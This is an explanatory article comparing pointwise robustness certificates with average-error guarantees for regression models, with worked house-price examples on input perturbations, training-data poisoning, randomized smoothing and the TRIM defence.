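# Certified robustness of individual regression predictions, compared with guarantees on average error

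## Regression models and the two ways to attack them

A regression model predicts a number, such as a price or a drug dose, from a list of measured features. An attacker can corrupt a prediction by altering the model's input or by tampering with the examples it learned from. Researchers have developed two kinds of mathematical guarantee against these attacks. One limits the model's average error over many cases. The other, called a certificate, limits how far any attack of a stated size can move a single prediction.

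### A house-price model

A model that estimates house sale prices can represent each house as a vector x, with one number per feature. The simplest model is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature, w·x is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights, and b is a constant. Suppose the only two features are floor area and distance from the nearest station, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with weights 3 and −4 respectively. If b is 3 and prices are in units of $100,000, a house with x = (0.6, 0.4) gets a prediction of 1.8 − 1.6 + 3 = 3.2, or $320,000.

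If that house sells for $300,000, the absolute error is 0.2 and the squared error is 0.04. The choice between them matters for large misses, because a $100,000 miss has ten times the absolute error of a $10,000 miss but a hundred times the squared error.

Training means choosing w and b to make the mean squared error small on past sales, the training data, usually with a penalty that discourages large weights. Test data are sales not used in training, and the error on them estimates how the model will do on new houses. Real models of this kind have more features but work the same way. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) uses data on 1,460 houses with 81 features, which became 275 when the categories were recoded as numbers.

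### Changing the input

A seller who fills in the form can overstate the floor area. Write the change as δ, so that the model receives x + δ in place of x. Without some limit on δ the question is empty, since the seller could simply describe a different house. The usual limit confines x + δ to a ball of radius r around x, and the shape of the ball depends on how one measures size:

- Under the ℓ2 norm, the size of δ is its ordinary length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). The features share one budget, so a large change to one leaves less for the others.
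- Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of δ is its largest single entry, ignoring sign. Every feature may move by r at the same time.
- Under the ℓ0 limit, the size of δ is the number of features that change at all. The attacker may rewrite a few fields completely and must leave the rest alone. (Strictly this is not a norm, because doubling δ leaves the count where it was.)

For a linear model, changing the input from x to x + δ changes the prediction by w·(x + δ) + b − (w·x + b) = w·δ. This change doesn't depend on x, so the worst shift is the same for every house. The attacker only has to choose the δ of size at most r that makes w·δ largest. The resulting shift is r times the *dual norm* of w, which is defined as the largest value of w·δ when δ has size at most 1.

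Under ℓ2, the best δ points along w, and the shift is r times the ℓ2 norm of w. Under ℓ∞, each feature can contribute at most r times the absolute value of its weight. The attacker reaches all of these maximums at once by moving each feature by r in the direction given by the sign of its weight, so the shift is r(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), or r times the ℓ1 norm of w.

Suppose w = (3, −4) and r = 0.1. The length of w is 5, so the worst ℓ2 shift is 0.5, or $50,000. The attacker reaches it with δ = (0.06, −0.08), which makes the house slightly bigger and slightly nearer the station. Under ℓ∞ the worst shift is 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7, or $70,000, with δ = (0.1, −0.1). Reversing the signs of δ lowers the predicted price by the same amounts. The ℓ∞ shift is larger because, for the same r, the ℓ∞ ball is a square that contains the ℓ2 disc, and its corners lie 0.14 from the centre.

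The ℓ0 case also needs a permitted range for each feature, because otherwise rewriting a single field could move the prediction without bound. If both features must lie between 0 and 1, an attacker who may rewrite one field can raise our house's prediction by 1.6 by placing it right beside the station, or lower it by 2.4 by placing it at the far end of the scale. Rewriting one field can change any house's prediction by at most 4, the size of the largest weight.

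How much an attack increases the *error* also depends on how wrong the model already was. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove that the worst squared error is (|y − f(x)| + r‖w‖*)², where y is the true value and ‖w‖* the dual norm. The two terms add because the attacker pushes the prediction further in the direction of the existing error. Our model overestimated by 0.2, so the attacker pushes the predicted price up, and the squared error rises from 0.04 to 0.49 under ℓ2 and to 0.81 under ℓ∞.

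So accuracy on clean data is by itself a poor guide to the effect of an attack. Ribeiro and Schön give an example with m features, each only weakly related to the target, in which the best predictor gives every feature the weight 1/√m. Its mean squared error is 1/m, which approaches zero as m grows. The ℓ2 norm of the weights stays at 1, but their ℓ1 norm is √m, so the largest shift an ℓ∞ attack can cause grows with m. With 10,000 features and r = 0.1, the ℓ2 attacker can move the prediction by 0.1 and the ℓ∞ attacker can move it by 10, on a target whose standard deviation is 1.

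The second number is somewhat misleading. The example holds the typical length of the whole input constant, so each feature shrinks as m grows, and at 10,000 features a change of 0.1 is much larger than the feature it alters. A radius is meaningful only relative to the scale of the data. For ℓ2 attacks on d uncorrelated features of unit variance, *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) therefore counts an attack as small only if r is negligible compared with √d, roughly the length of a typical input. Still, the mechanism is real, and it does not require a neural network. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) recounts that researchers at first suspected the nonlinearity of deep networks caused their weakness to small input changes, but dropped that idea after finding the same weakness in purely linear models.

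### Why a number needs a tolerance

Most work on attacks of this kind concerns classifiers, which output a label. Success is easy to define in that setting because the label either changes or stays the same. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines x′ as an adversarial example if it lies close to x and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

Under that test, the house-price model would count as broken at every house and every radius, because any δ with w·δ ≠ 0 changes the output, if only by a cent. Some regressors, such as decision trees, are flat in places, so a small change in the input may not affect their output, but a general definition can't rely on that. The definition therefore needs a tolerance, ε, that specifies how large a change in the output is too large. Someone has to choose ε based on how the prediction will be used, because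 the mathematics doesn't determine it. A $50,000 change may be harmless in a rough portfolio valuation but ruinous in a mortgage decision.

In classification, nobody has to choose the tolerance ε, because the distance from the prediction to the decision boundary serves the same purpose. Suppose the same model only had to report whether a house is worth more than $300,000. Our house, at 3.2, is 0.2 above the threshold, so any smaller shift leaves the answer unchanged. Regression has no such boundary unless the user sets one. In Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, the user supplies a lower and an upper limit for the prediction, and the guarantee is that the prediction stays between them.

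Once ε is fixed, the linear formula also gives the largest r that keeps the shift within ε, which is ε divided by the dual norm of w. With a tolerance of $30,000, that radius is 0.06 under ℓ2 and about 0.043 under ℓ∞. The user must also decide whether to measure the deviation from the original prediction or from the true value. The ℓ2 attack above moves the prediction from 3.2 to 3.7, which is 0.5 from the original prediction but 0.7 from the actual sale price.

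### Tampering with the training data

Poisoning happens before training. The attacker inserts false sales into the training data, deletes real ones, or changes the recorded prices (called "labels", a term borrowed from classification). The owner then unknowingly trains the model on the corrupted data, which distorts its predictions even on unaltered inputs.

Here the natural measure of attack size is the number of altered examples, which depends on what counts as one alteration. Hammoudeh and Lowd count insertions and deletions. Overwriting one price amounts to deleting a sale and inserting another, so it counts as two alterations under their measure, but as one if the unit is a replacement.

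The worst case has no simple formula because a false sale affects the model through the whole of training, so Jagielski and colleagues search for damaging points. Their procedure starts with a set of false examples, trains the model on these and the real data together, and measures its error. It then nudges each false example in the direction that raises the error, retrains, and repeats this until the error stops rising. An attacker has more freedom in regression than in classification, because the false price can be any number in the allowed range rather than one of a few labels.

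On the house data, with prices rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and false sales making up 20% of the training set, an attack of this type adapted from classification gave lasso regression (a linear model with an ℓ1 penalty on its weights) a mean squared error of 0.054. Letting the attacker also tune the false prices, and target the error on held-out data instead of training data, raised this to 0.369. The square root of that figure gives a typical error of about 60% of the price range. In this comparison, tuning the prices increased the error only when combined with the new target; on its own, it gave an error of 0.052.

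The same researchers attacked a model that predicts doses of the anticoagulant warfarin. At the same poisoning rate, the attack changed patients' predicted doses under lasso by a median of 139% and by 359% at the 90th percentile, a spread that an average alone would not show.

The attacker's aim matters for the same reason. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish *availability* attacks, which spoil predictions indiscriminately, from *integrity* attacks, which change particular predictions and leave the others intact. Their experiments all test availability attacks, for which mean squared error is a sensible measure. Mispricing one house among thousands would barely change the mean, so mean squared error is a poor measure of an attack with that aim.

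### What the attacker knows

In a *white-box* attack on the input, the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters, and in a *black-box* attack only its outputs. For poisoning, Jagielski and colleagues assume that a white-box attacker also has the training data. Their black-box attacker knows the features and the learning algorithm but not the training data or the trained parameters, and can collect a substitute dataset to practise on.

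Keeping the training data secret gave little protection. On the health and loan datasets, false points designed on substitute data caused between 0.93 and 1.30 times as much error in the real model as the fully informed attack. Results on the house data varied more. Compared with its fully informed version, the strongest attack did less than half the damage against ridge regression (which penalises the ℓ2 norm of the weights), but 1.78 times the damage against lasso. A ratio above 1 is possible because the search does not necessarily find the worst attack, even with full information.

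That last fact is the main argument for proofs over experiments in this area. Even if a model survives every attack that has been tried, a better search may find one that succeeds. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore assume the attacker has perfect knowledge of the learner and the defence. A guarantee that covers every attack within the limit holds even against such an attacker.

### Five sales, some of them false

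The simplest poisoning problem has no features. Suppose the model prices a house by combining five comparable sales, at $280,000, $300,000, $310,000, $330,000 and $380,000, into one number. It could use the mean, the median (the middle value), or a trimmed mean, which drops a fraction α of the values from each end and averages the rest. With α = 0.2, the trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest of the five sales.

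Now let an attacker replace the cheapest sales, one after another, with false ones at $3.8 million. In thousands of dollars:

| False sales | Mean | Trimmed mean (α = 0.2) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 313 | 310 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 340 | 330 |
| 2 | 1,724 | 1,503 | 380 |
| 3 | 2,422 | 2,660 | 3,800 |

One false sale distorts the mean, and the distortion grows with the error in its price. The trimmed mean discards one false sale but cannot discard a second. The median stays within the range of the genuine prices as long as false sales are a minority.

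Statisticians summarise this with the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of the values that an attacker must replace to move the result arbitrarily far. *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* (Zuo, 2006) gives the formulas for n values: 1/n for the mean, (⌊αn⌋ + 1)/n for the trimmed mean and ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n for the median, where the brackets mean rounding down. For our five sales these come to 1/5, 2/5 and 3/5. As n grows, the formulas approach the more commonly quoted figures of 0 for the mean and 50% for the median, and α for the trimmed mean.

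The classical breakdown point counts only attacks that can move a statistic arbitrarily far, so it ignores large but finite changes. Two false sales raise the median by $70,000 without breaking it down, and they would raise it by the same amount if they were priced at $400,000. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) replaces the infinite deviation with a chosen one and looks for the smallest share of the data that an attacker must change to move the statistic by at least that much. As the chosen deviation goes to infinity, this share becomes the classical breakdown point.

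The choice of tolerance can alter the ranking. At a tolerance of $50,000, the median and the trimmed mean both withstand one false sale, which can move the median by at most $20,000 and the trimmed mean by at most about $27,000. Two false sales can push either of them past the limit. The median does better in the classical count, where it takes three false sales to break it and two to break the trimmed mean, but that advantage appears only at deviations larger than this user would accept. At a tolerance of $25,000, the median is more robust, since one false sale is enough to push the trimmed mean past the limit. The result also depends on the data. If the five sales had been closer together, the same two false sales would have moved the median less.

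## What a bound on average error says, and what a certificate for one prediction says

The mean squared error of the house-price model on test data is an average over houses, and it also assumes that nobody has altered the inputs. These are separate choices, although the phrase "average-case" can refer to either. A guarantee may cover the average over a dataset or distribution (an *average-case guarantee*, in the sense used from here on) or one particular prediction (a *pointwise guarantee*, or certificate). Whichever it covers, it may allow for no perturbation, for random perturbations, or for the worst δ that an attacker could choose. That makes six combinations:

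| Perturbation | Average over cases | One case (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| None | E[(f(x) − y)²] ≤ B | (f(x) − y)² ≤ ε² |
| Random δ | E[(f(x + δ) − y)²] ≤ B | E_δ[(f(x + δ) − y)²] ≤ ε² |
| Worst δ of size at most r | E[max_δ (f(x + δ) − y)²] ≤ B | max_δ (f(x + δ) − y)² ≤ ε² |

E is an average over the test cases, and in the random row also over δ. E_δ is an average over δ alone. B is the bound on the average, and ε is the tolerance, which in this table applies to the distance from the true value y.

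The worst ℓ2 attack of size 0.1 raised our house's squared error from 0.04 to 0.49. If noise moves the input the same distance in a random direction, the expected squared error is 0.165. Now add a second house that the model prices exactly right. Its squared error is 0 without any change to the input, 0.125 in expectation under random noise, and 0.25 under the worst attack, so the averages over the two houses are 0.02, 0.145 and 0.37. A developer could truthfully promise a mean squared error of at most 0.4 under the worst attack, even though the first house's error reaches 0.49.

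The gap between the effects of random and worst-case perturbations widens with the number of features. For a linear model with d features, the typical (root-mean-square) shift from a random direction is 1/√d times the worst shift, because most random directions are nearly at right angles to the weights. With 275 features, that is about 6%. So a model can pass many random trials and still be easy to attack. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) criticizes earlier work for assessing robustness by sampling, because if the sample misses the inputs where the model fails, the tester wrongly concludes that there are none.

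Within a column, a bound for the worst δ covers the unperturbed input, because the attacker can choose δ = 0. It also covers random noise that never exceeds r, but not Gaussian noise, which occasionally exceeds any fixed limit. A bound for random noise doesn't cover the unperturbed input, because a decision tree could be badly wrong in a tiny region around x and the average over the noise would hardly change.

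The two kinds of guarantee also differ in when they are computed. For image classifiers, *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev) distinguishes a *distributional* guarantee, which rests on a robustness score computed in advance on a test set, from an *individual* guarantee, which the system computes for each input as it arrives.

Some guarantees seem to the user to cover each prediction but bound only an average. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, propose a fast check that approves or rejects each input to a classifier. Their certification step runs the model once per input, whereas a standard certificate of the kind they want to replace runs it about 2,000 times. In exchange, they bound only the rate of false approvals, which is the probability, averaged over inputs, that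 the check approves an input *and* an attack has changed its label. This rate stays below a chosen level, such as 5%, even if the attacker chooses the worst perturbation for each input, but the guarantee doesn't hold for any particular input, class or subgroup.

That rate is a share of all inputs, not of the approved ones. In a test on ImageNet photographs, the check approved 56% of inputs, compared with 70% for the slower certificate. With 56% of inputs approved, a 5% limit on the rate would allow nearly 9% of the approvals to be false.

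### How large one error can be when the average is small

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, with errors measured in thousands of dollars and a mean squared error of 4, so a typical error is $2,000. The squared errors add up to 4,000, so if 999 predictions are exact, the remaining one can be off by √4,000 ≈ 63, or about $63,000. In general, n predictions with mean squared error B allow a single error as large as √(nB), so the limit on the worst error loosens as the dataset grows. A mean *absolute* error of 2 gives an even looser limit, because it allows one error of 2,000, or $2 million.

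The bound on the average does limit how many predictions can be far off. Each error of t or more adds at least t² to the sum of squared errors, so at most nB/t² predictions can be that far off. This is Markov's inequality applied to the squared error. With B = 4 and t = 10, at most 40 of the 1,000 predictions, or 4%, can be wrong by $10,000 or more. This limit can't be lowered without further information, because 40 errors of exactly 10 and 960 of zero give a mean squared error of exactly 4.

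Whether a 4% failure rate is acceptable depends on who chooses the house. A bank valuing a large portfolio can tolerate it. But an attacker who wants one house mispriced chooses that house first, and the inequality does not identify which 40 houses are vulnerable. If they are all in one small town, everybody there gets a bad valuation while the overall average stays at 4.

What the 4% covers also depends on which row of the table B comes from. If B bounds the error on unaltered inputs, the 4% applies only to unaltered inputs. To limit the share of houses on which some attack would succeed, the developer needs a bound on the average *worst-case* error. Hammoudeh and Lowd make a similar criticism of TRIM, the poisoning defence that Jagielski and colleagues proposed. They say it bounds the mean error on the clean training data but does not show how robust any single prediction is.

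### From certificates back to averages

Certificates for every prediction imply a bound on the average error. If each prediction stays within ε of its true value under every permitted attack, the mean squared error under attack is at most ε².

Many certificates instead limit how far an attack can move a prediction from its clean value, so a bound on the error under attack must also include the clean error. If a clean prediction is off by e and an attack can move it by at most ε, the error under attack is at most |e| + ε. If the same ε applies to every prediction in the dataset, the root mean squared error under attack is at most the clean root mean squared error plus ε. For example, if the clean mean squared error is 4 and ε is 3, the root mean squared error under attack is at most 2 + 3 = 5, and the mean squared error is at most 25.

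If even one prediction lacks a certificate, the certificates for the others don't guarantee a bound on the average error. Suppose certificates keep 990 of the 1,000 predictions within $3,000 of the truth. An attacker may still be able to make the errors on the other ten, and therefore the average error, arbitrarily large.

Limiting the range of outputs restores a bound on the average error. If true prices and predictions all lie between zero and $1 million, no error can exceed 1,000 in thousands of dollars, and the mean squared error is at most 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or about 10,009. Its square root is about $100,000, and almost all of that comes from the ten houses without certificates. A developer can impose such a range by clipping the model's outputs, but the bound is useful only if the range is narrow or nearly every case has a certificate.

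### Where to measure the deviation from

Many certified predictors don't deploy the model as trained. They use *randomized smoothing*, which runs the original regressor (the *base model*, f) on many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added, and combines the outputs into a single prediction. The resulting predictor is the *smoothed model*, g. In Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, g(x) is the average of the base model's outputs over the noise. For a linear base model the noise cancels and g equals f, but for a curved or jagged one the two can differ. A user can then measure a deviation from any of three reference points:

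- the true value, y;
- the deployed model's own prediction on the unperturbed input, g(x);
- the unsmoothed model's prediction on that input, f(x).

Suppose a house sold for 3.0, the base model predicts 3.2, the deployed smoothed model predicts 3.4, and the tolerance is 0.3. An attack then pushes the smoothed prediction to 3.6. The new prediction is 0.2 from the smoothed model's original prediction, which is within the tolerance, but 0.4 from the base model's prediction, which exceeds it. The smoothed prediction was already out of tolerance relative to the sale price before the attack, with an error of 0.4.

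When the model is in use, nobody knows y. The developer can compute f at the received input by running the base model once, and can estimate g from a finite number of noisy copies of that input. Zhang and Frank centre their certificate on g, so that |g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every δ of ℓ2 length at most r. They argue that g is the prediction the user receives, and they object to earlier smoothing certificates for regression that used f(x) as the centre.

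To convert a certificate from one reference point to another, add the distance between the points to the bound. In the example, a prediction certified to stay within 0.3 of 3.4 must also stay within 0.5 of 3.2. The same method would work for the true value, but the distance to the true value is the model's own error, which is unknown at deployment.

The permitted interval doesn't have to be centred on any of these. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe an attacker who wants to maximize the error against the true target, but they certify that the prediction stays within limits the user sets. For a drug dose, those limits might be the range a doctor considers safe for the patient.

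### A stable prediction can be wrong

A model that returns $320,000 for every house has an unlimited certified radius at any tolerance, because no change to the input affects its prediction. If the developer chose that figure before looking at any sales, poisoning can't affect it either. When a mansion sells for $3 million, the certificate is still valid even though the prediction is $2.68 million too low.

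Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, describes a certificate of constancy for a classifier's prediction this way: "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". He prefers this to a guarantee about the whole test distribution for sensitive decisions, such as loans or parole, where the concern is that somebody tampered with the training data to force a particular outcome. The guarantee is slightly weaker in regression, because an attack may still have made a wrong prediction worse by up to ε.

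Constant predictors also show why a large certified radius is a poor score on its own. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius, although researchers widely use that average to track progress. The average also hides which predictions are robust. Ten predictions that each have a radius of 0.9 average 0.9. If one prediction has a radius of 10 and the other nine have a radius of zero, the average is 1.0, but those nine have no certified protection against an attacker with a budget of 0.5.

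Sun and colleagues found a similar problem in practice, where existing training methods raised the average radius but consistently made models less robust on hard examples. Their own strategies, which included discarding hard examples outright, achieved the best average radius then reported on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

### Certified accuracy

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test cases for which |f(x + δ) − y| ≤ ε for every δ of size at most r, so a stable prediction counts only if it is also within ε of y. For a linear model, a test case meets this condition exactly when the clean error plus r times the dual norm of the weights is at most ε.

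Suppose five houses sold for $180,000, $260,000, $300,000, $350,000 and $500,000, and the linear model missed these prices by $5,000, $10,000, $20,000, $35,000 and $60,000 respectively. Its weights have ℓ2 length 5, so an attack of size 0.05 can add $25,000 to each error and an attack of size 0.1 can add $50,000. With a tolerance of $50,000, the linear model and the constant predictor compare as follows:

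| Attack size r (ℓ2) | Linear model | Always $320,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.05 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.1 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The constant predictor's unlimited radius no longer counts on the three houses it misprices. The predictor does best at r = 0.1, and it should, because a user with this tolerance would do better on these five houses by ignoring the features when the attacker is that strong.

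Each house scores one or zero, and certified accuracy is the mean of these scores, so it is an average of pointwise results. We can't tell from a certified accuracy of 3 out of 5 whether the next house will pass. At deployment, we can run only the stability half of the check, because the full check needs the true price.

For most models, finding the exact worst δ takes too much computation, so the score is an estimate. A *sound* certifier approves a prediction only if no permitted attack could push it out of tolerance, but it may fail to approve some predictions that meet this condition. Certified accuracy is therefore at or below the true share of predictions that withstand attack. Testing predictions against known attacks gives a figure at or above the true share.

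*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) proves a corresponding result for classifiers. Certified accuracy, which the paper calls verified robust accuracy, is a lower bound on the accuracy that remains under any attack within the limit. The proof assumes that the true label doesn't change when the input moves by up to r. In regression, the true value usually varies continuously with the features, so this assumption may not hold. If a seller misreports the floor area, the house and its true price don't change, and the argument still applies. If the seller builds an extension, the true price changes, and a prediction that doesn't change with it may become wrong.

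That theorem concerns the whole distribution of inputs, while a developer can only measure a test set. Mangal and colleagues note that standard results such as Hoeffding's inequality can relate the test result to the whole distribution. If 1,000 houses drawn at random give a certified accuracy of 70%, then with 95% confidence the certified accuracy for the population they came from is at least 66%. A change in the housing market would invalidate that inference, but not a certificate computed for a particular new house.

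Certified accuracy also works for poisoning, with the number of altered training examples in place of r. Rosenfeld tested a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, with an attacker flipping training labels. With 4% of the labels flipped, an undefended neural network did worse than random guessing, while the certified accuracy was still 75% for every possible choice of which labels to flip.

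### Whether a certificate makes a model secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that certificates don't yet provide what people who deploy them are likely to expect. For a classifier, a certificate gives a distance from the received input within which the model's label stays the same. That distance depends only on the model and the input, so it doesn't show whether the label is correct. A constant classifier gets the best possible certificates because it gives every input the same label.

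This leads to what they call a paradox of "detection without distinction". A certificate can rule out adversarial examples near the received input, but it can't rule out that the received input is one itself. A wrong prediction can get a certificate, and so can an input that an attacker has already altered.

Mangal and colleagues gave the best reply to this step in their paper two years earlier. Suppose the attacker changes x to x′ by at most r, and the system then certifies its prediction at x′ for all inputs within r of x′. Distance is the same in both directions, so the original x is one of those inputs, and the model must give it the same label as x′. In regression, the prediction at x must be within ε of the prediction at x′.

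The reply works only if the attacker stays within the limit. With a tolerance of $30,000, the linear house model has a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.06 at every input. An attacker who moves our house by 0.05 can raise its predicted price from $320,000 to $345,000, and the certificate at the altered input correctly implies that the original prediction is within $30,000 of the new one. An attacker who moves it by 0.1 can raise the predicted price to $370,000. The altered input gets the same certificate, even though the original prediction is now $50,000 away. Cullen and colleagues are therefore right that certification can't identify an attacked input, but the user doesn't need to identify attacks within the radius.

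An altered input can't always be restored by another alteration of the same kind. Fischer and colleagues note that rotating a digital image and then rotating it back doesn't restore the original, because each rotation recalculates the pixels on a grid. A certificate against further rotations of the received image may therefore not cover the clean one. Other attacks require a certificate against the opposite operation. In an example from Zargarbashi and colleagues, someone who receives a sentence with inserted words needs a guarantee against deletions. Similarly, if an attacker can poison the data only by inserting false sales, a certificate computed on the received data has to cover their removal.

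Cullen and colleagues also object that the norm in the certificate may not match what a real attacker can do. In the house model, an attacker who can change each of the two features by 0.05 can make a change with an ℓ2 length of 0.071. This is outside a radius of 0.06, although each feature changes by less than 0.06, and it can shift the price by $35,000. An ℓ2 certificate that covers an attacker who can change each of d features by a given amount needs a radius √d times that amount, or nearly 17 times for 275 features.

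Mangal and colleagues defend norm limits as a minimum requirement for safe use in security-critical settings. They argue that nobody can formally define the broader idea of two inputs "meaning the same" in a way that would allow certification. This is a good reason to study norm-bounded attacks, but it doesn't answer the objection that a model certified against them may still be insecure.

Cullen and colleagues' remaining premises are that practitioners lack clear criteria for comparing certification schemes, and that users who hear that robustness is "guaranteed" may trust a system more than the proof warrants. No theorem can solve these problems, and regression probably makes them worse, because a user has to understand the tolerance and the reference point as well as the norm and the radius. Mangal and colleagues limit their paper to classifiers, and remark that the definition of robustness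 for continuous outputs varies with the application.

A system can act on the certificates it computes, for example by withholding any prediction that fails the check or sending it to a person. But a failed check guarantees nothing about the prediction, and *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can force certified classifiers to reject inputs they would otherwise have classified correctly.

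## Guarantees on averages: error and coverage

TRIM, a poisoning defence by Jagielski and colleagues, assumes that most of the training data are genuine and fits the model only to points that are consistent with each other. Its guarantee bounds the average error over part of the training data. Other methods bound the average error on new cases, the average error under attacks on the input, or how often an interval contains the true value.

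### How TRIM works

Suppose the training data contain n genuine sales and ηn false ones. The owner knows both numbers but can't tell which sales are false. TRIM then proceeds as follows:

1. Pick n sales at random from the full set and fit a linear model to them.
2. Compute the model's error on every sale, including those left out, and keep the n sales with the smallest errors.
3. Refit the model to the sales just kept.
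4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can raise the loss. For a fixed model, the n chosen sales have the smallest possible sum of squared errors, and for a fixed set of sales, refitting finds the best model. The number of possible subsets is finite, so the procedure must stop. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, it took at most a few dozen rounds.

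The guarantee concerns the best possible outcome of this search, meaning the model and subset of n sales that together have the lowest loss of all. Let L be the loss of an ordinary fit to the genuine sales alone. Those n sales are one of the available subsets, so the lowest loss is at most L, and the squared errors on the n kept sales add up to at most nL. At most ηn of the kept sales are false, so at least (1 − η)n are genuine. Even if the genuine ones account for the whole sum, their mean squared error is at most nL divided by (1 − η)n:

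mean squared error on the kept genuine sales ≤ L / (1 − η)

At η = 0.2 the limit is 1.25L. The result holds for any false sales, as long as there are fewer of them than genuine ones, and requires no assumptions about the distribution of the data. If the training method penalises large weights, L includes the penalty, which loosens the bound. η is the ratio of false sales to genuine ones, so when false sales make up 20% of the whole training set, η is 0.25 and the limit is 1.33L.

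### When the search stops too early

Jagielski and colleagues prove the bound for the lowest-loss solution but acknowledge that TRIM may stop at a local minimum, and that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to do better. The difference between the two solutions matters in a small example, where a model with no features predicts the mean of the sales it keeps. Three genuine sales are at $280,000, $300,000 and $320,000, and an attacker adds two false ones at $410,000.

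TRIM starts from three of the five sales, chosen at random. If at most one of them is false, it ends with the three genuine sales and predicts $300,000. If two are false, which happens for three of the ten possible choices, it ends with the $320,000 sale and the two false ones. The mean of these three is $380,000, and the two sales left out are further from it than the three kept, so nothing changes in the next round.

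In thousands of dollars, L is about 267 and η is 2/3, so the theorem would limit the squared error on the kept genuine sale to 800. The actual squared error is 60² = 3,600. Running TRIM from many random starts and choosing the result with the lowest loss makes a bad stop less likely, but it doesn't prove that the best run found the overall minimum.

### What happened in experiments

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on the house prices, on warfarin doses and on interest rates from the lending platform Lending Club. They used 1,400 records from each dataset, a third of them for training, and let false points make up between 4% and 20% of the training set.

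Their strongest attack multiplied the mean squared error of ridge regression on the house data by 60. For both ridge and lasso, TRIM kept the error on all three datasets at most 1% above that of a model trained on clean data. Older methods did much worse on the attacked house data. RANSAC, which fits many random subsets and rejects those with too many outliers, left the error at 4.66 times its clean value. Huber regression, which limits the influence of large errors, had more than three times the error of the undefended model. Jagielski and colleagues attribute these failures to false points that look too much like genuine ones to stand out as outliers.

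These results are much better than the theorem guarantees, but they come from attacks that chose their false points to damage an undefended model. An attacker who knows that the owner uses TRIM can choose different points. TRIM also needs the number of false points as an input. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested it with estimates of the poisoned share from 0 to 10% and found that it depends heavily on an accurate estimate. Test error can rise if the estimate is too low, which leaves false points in the data, or too high, which discards genuine ones.

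### Genuine sales that the bound leaves out

The theorem covers only the genuine sales that TRIM keeps. TRIM can drop up to ηn other genuine sales, and the bound doesn't limit the error on any of them.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 genuine sales are in one seaside town, and the model has a feature that equals 1 for houses there and 0 elsewhere. An attacker adds 200 false sales in the town, each priced exactly $200,000 below what the clean model would predict. TRIM has to drop 200 of the 1,200 sales. If it drops the false ones, its loss is the clean model's loss on the genuine sales. If it drops the 100 genuine sales in the town and the 100 worst-fitting sales elsewhere, it can fit all the false sales perfectly by lowering that feature's weight, and the loss is smaller. So even a perfect search for the smallest loss would not return the clean model. TRIM also tends to reach the model that fits the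 false sales from a random start, because false sales outnumber genuine ones in the town by two to one.

The model now underprices every house in the town by about $200,000, and the theorem still holds. If the clean mean squared error was 400, in squared thousands of dollars, the theorem guarantees a mean squared error of at most 500 on the 800 genuine sales that were kept. The town alone adds about 0.1 × 200² = 4,000 to the mean squared error over all 1,000 genuine sales.

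Jagielski and colleagues argue informally that, for small η, the error on the genuine sales TRIM keeps is close to the error on all the genuine sales, whichever ones it keeps. This is reasonable when the missing sales resemble the rest, but here the attacker determined which sales would be missing. The paper's formal theorem doesn't include this claim. It also doesn't cover houses outside the training data, so it gives no limit on the error for the next house the model prices.

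### A bound on the error for new cases

Klivans, Kothari and Meka (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression*, prove a bound that does extend to new cases. Their attacker sees a sample from some distribution and overwrites a share η of it, features and prices alike, so η is now a share of the whole sample. The learner knows η. With high probability, the expected squared error of their linear model on a new, clean case is at most

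(1 + c√η) · opt + c√η · √E[(y − w*·x)⁴] + a small remainder

Here w* is the best linear function for the clean distribution, opt is its expected squared error, and c depends on the distribution of the features. The remainder shrinks as the sample grows. The model clips its predictions to the range of the prices. If the true prices are an exact linear function of the features, the first two terms vanish, and enough data can make the error as small as desired, despite the corruption.

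The bound requires a condition on the moments of the features, called *hypercontractivity*. There must be a constant C such that, for every vector of weights v,

E[(v·x)⁴] ≤ C² · (E[(v·x)²])²

The condition rules out any weighted sum of the features that is almost always close to zero but very large on rare occasions. Gaussian features satisfy it with C² = 3. The algorithm also requires the inequality to have a *sum-of-squares* proof, a proof of a particular algebraic form. Such proofs exist for Gaussians and many other standard distributions.

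To see why the condition helps, suppose a linear model fits a large subset of the corrupted sample well. Its error on the clean data has two parts, one from the points that are also in the subset and one from the remaining fraction η. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second part is at most √η times the square root of the average fourth power of the error. That average could be enormous if the model had very large errors on a few unusual houses. Hypercontractivity limits it to a multiple of the square of the mean squared error, plus a term for the noise in the prices, and rearranging gives the bound.

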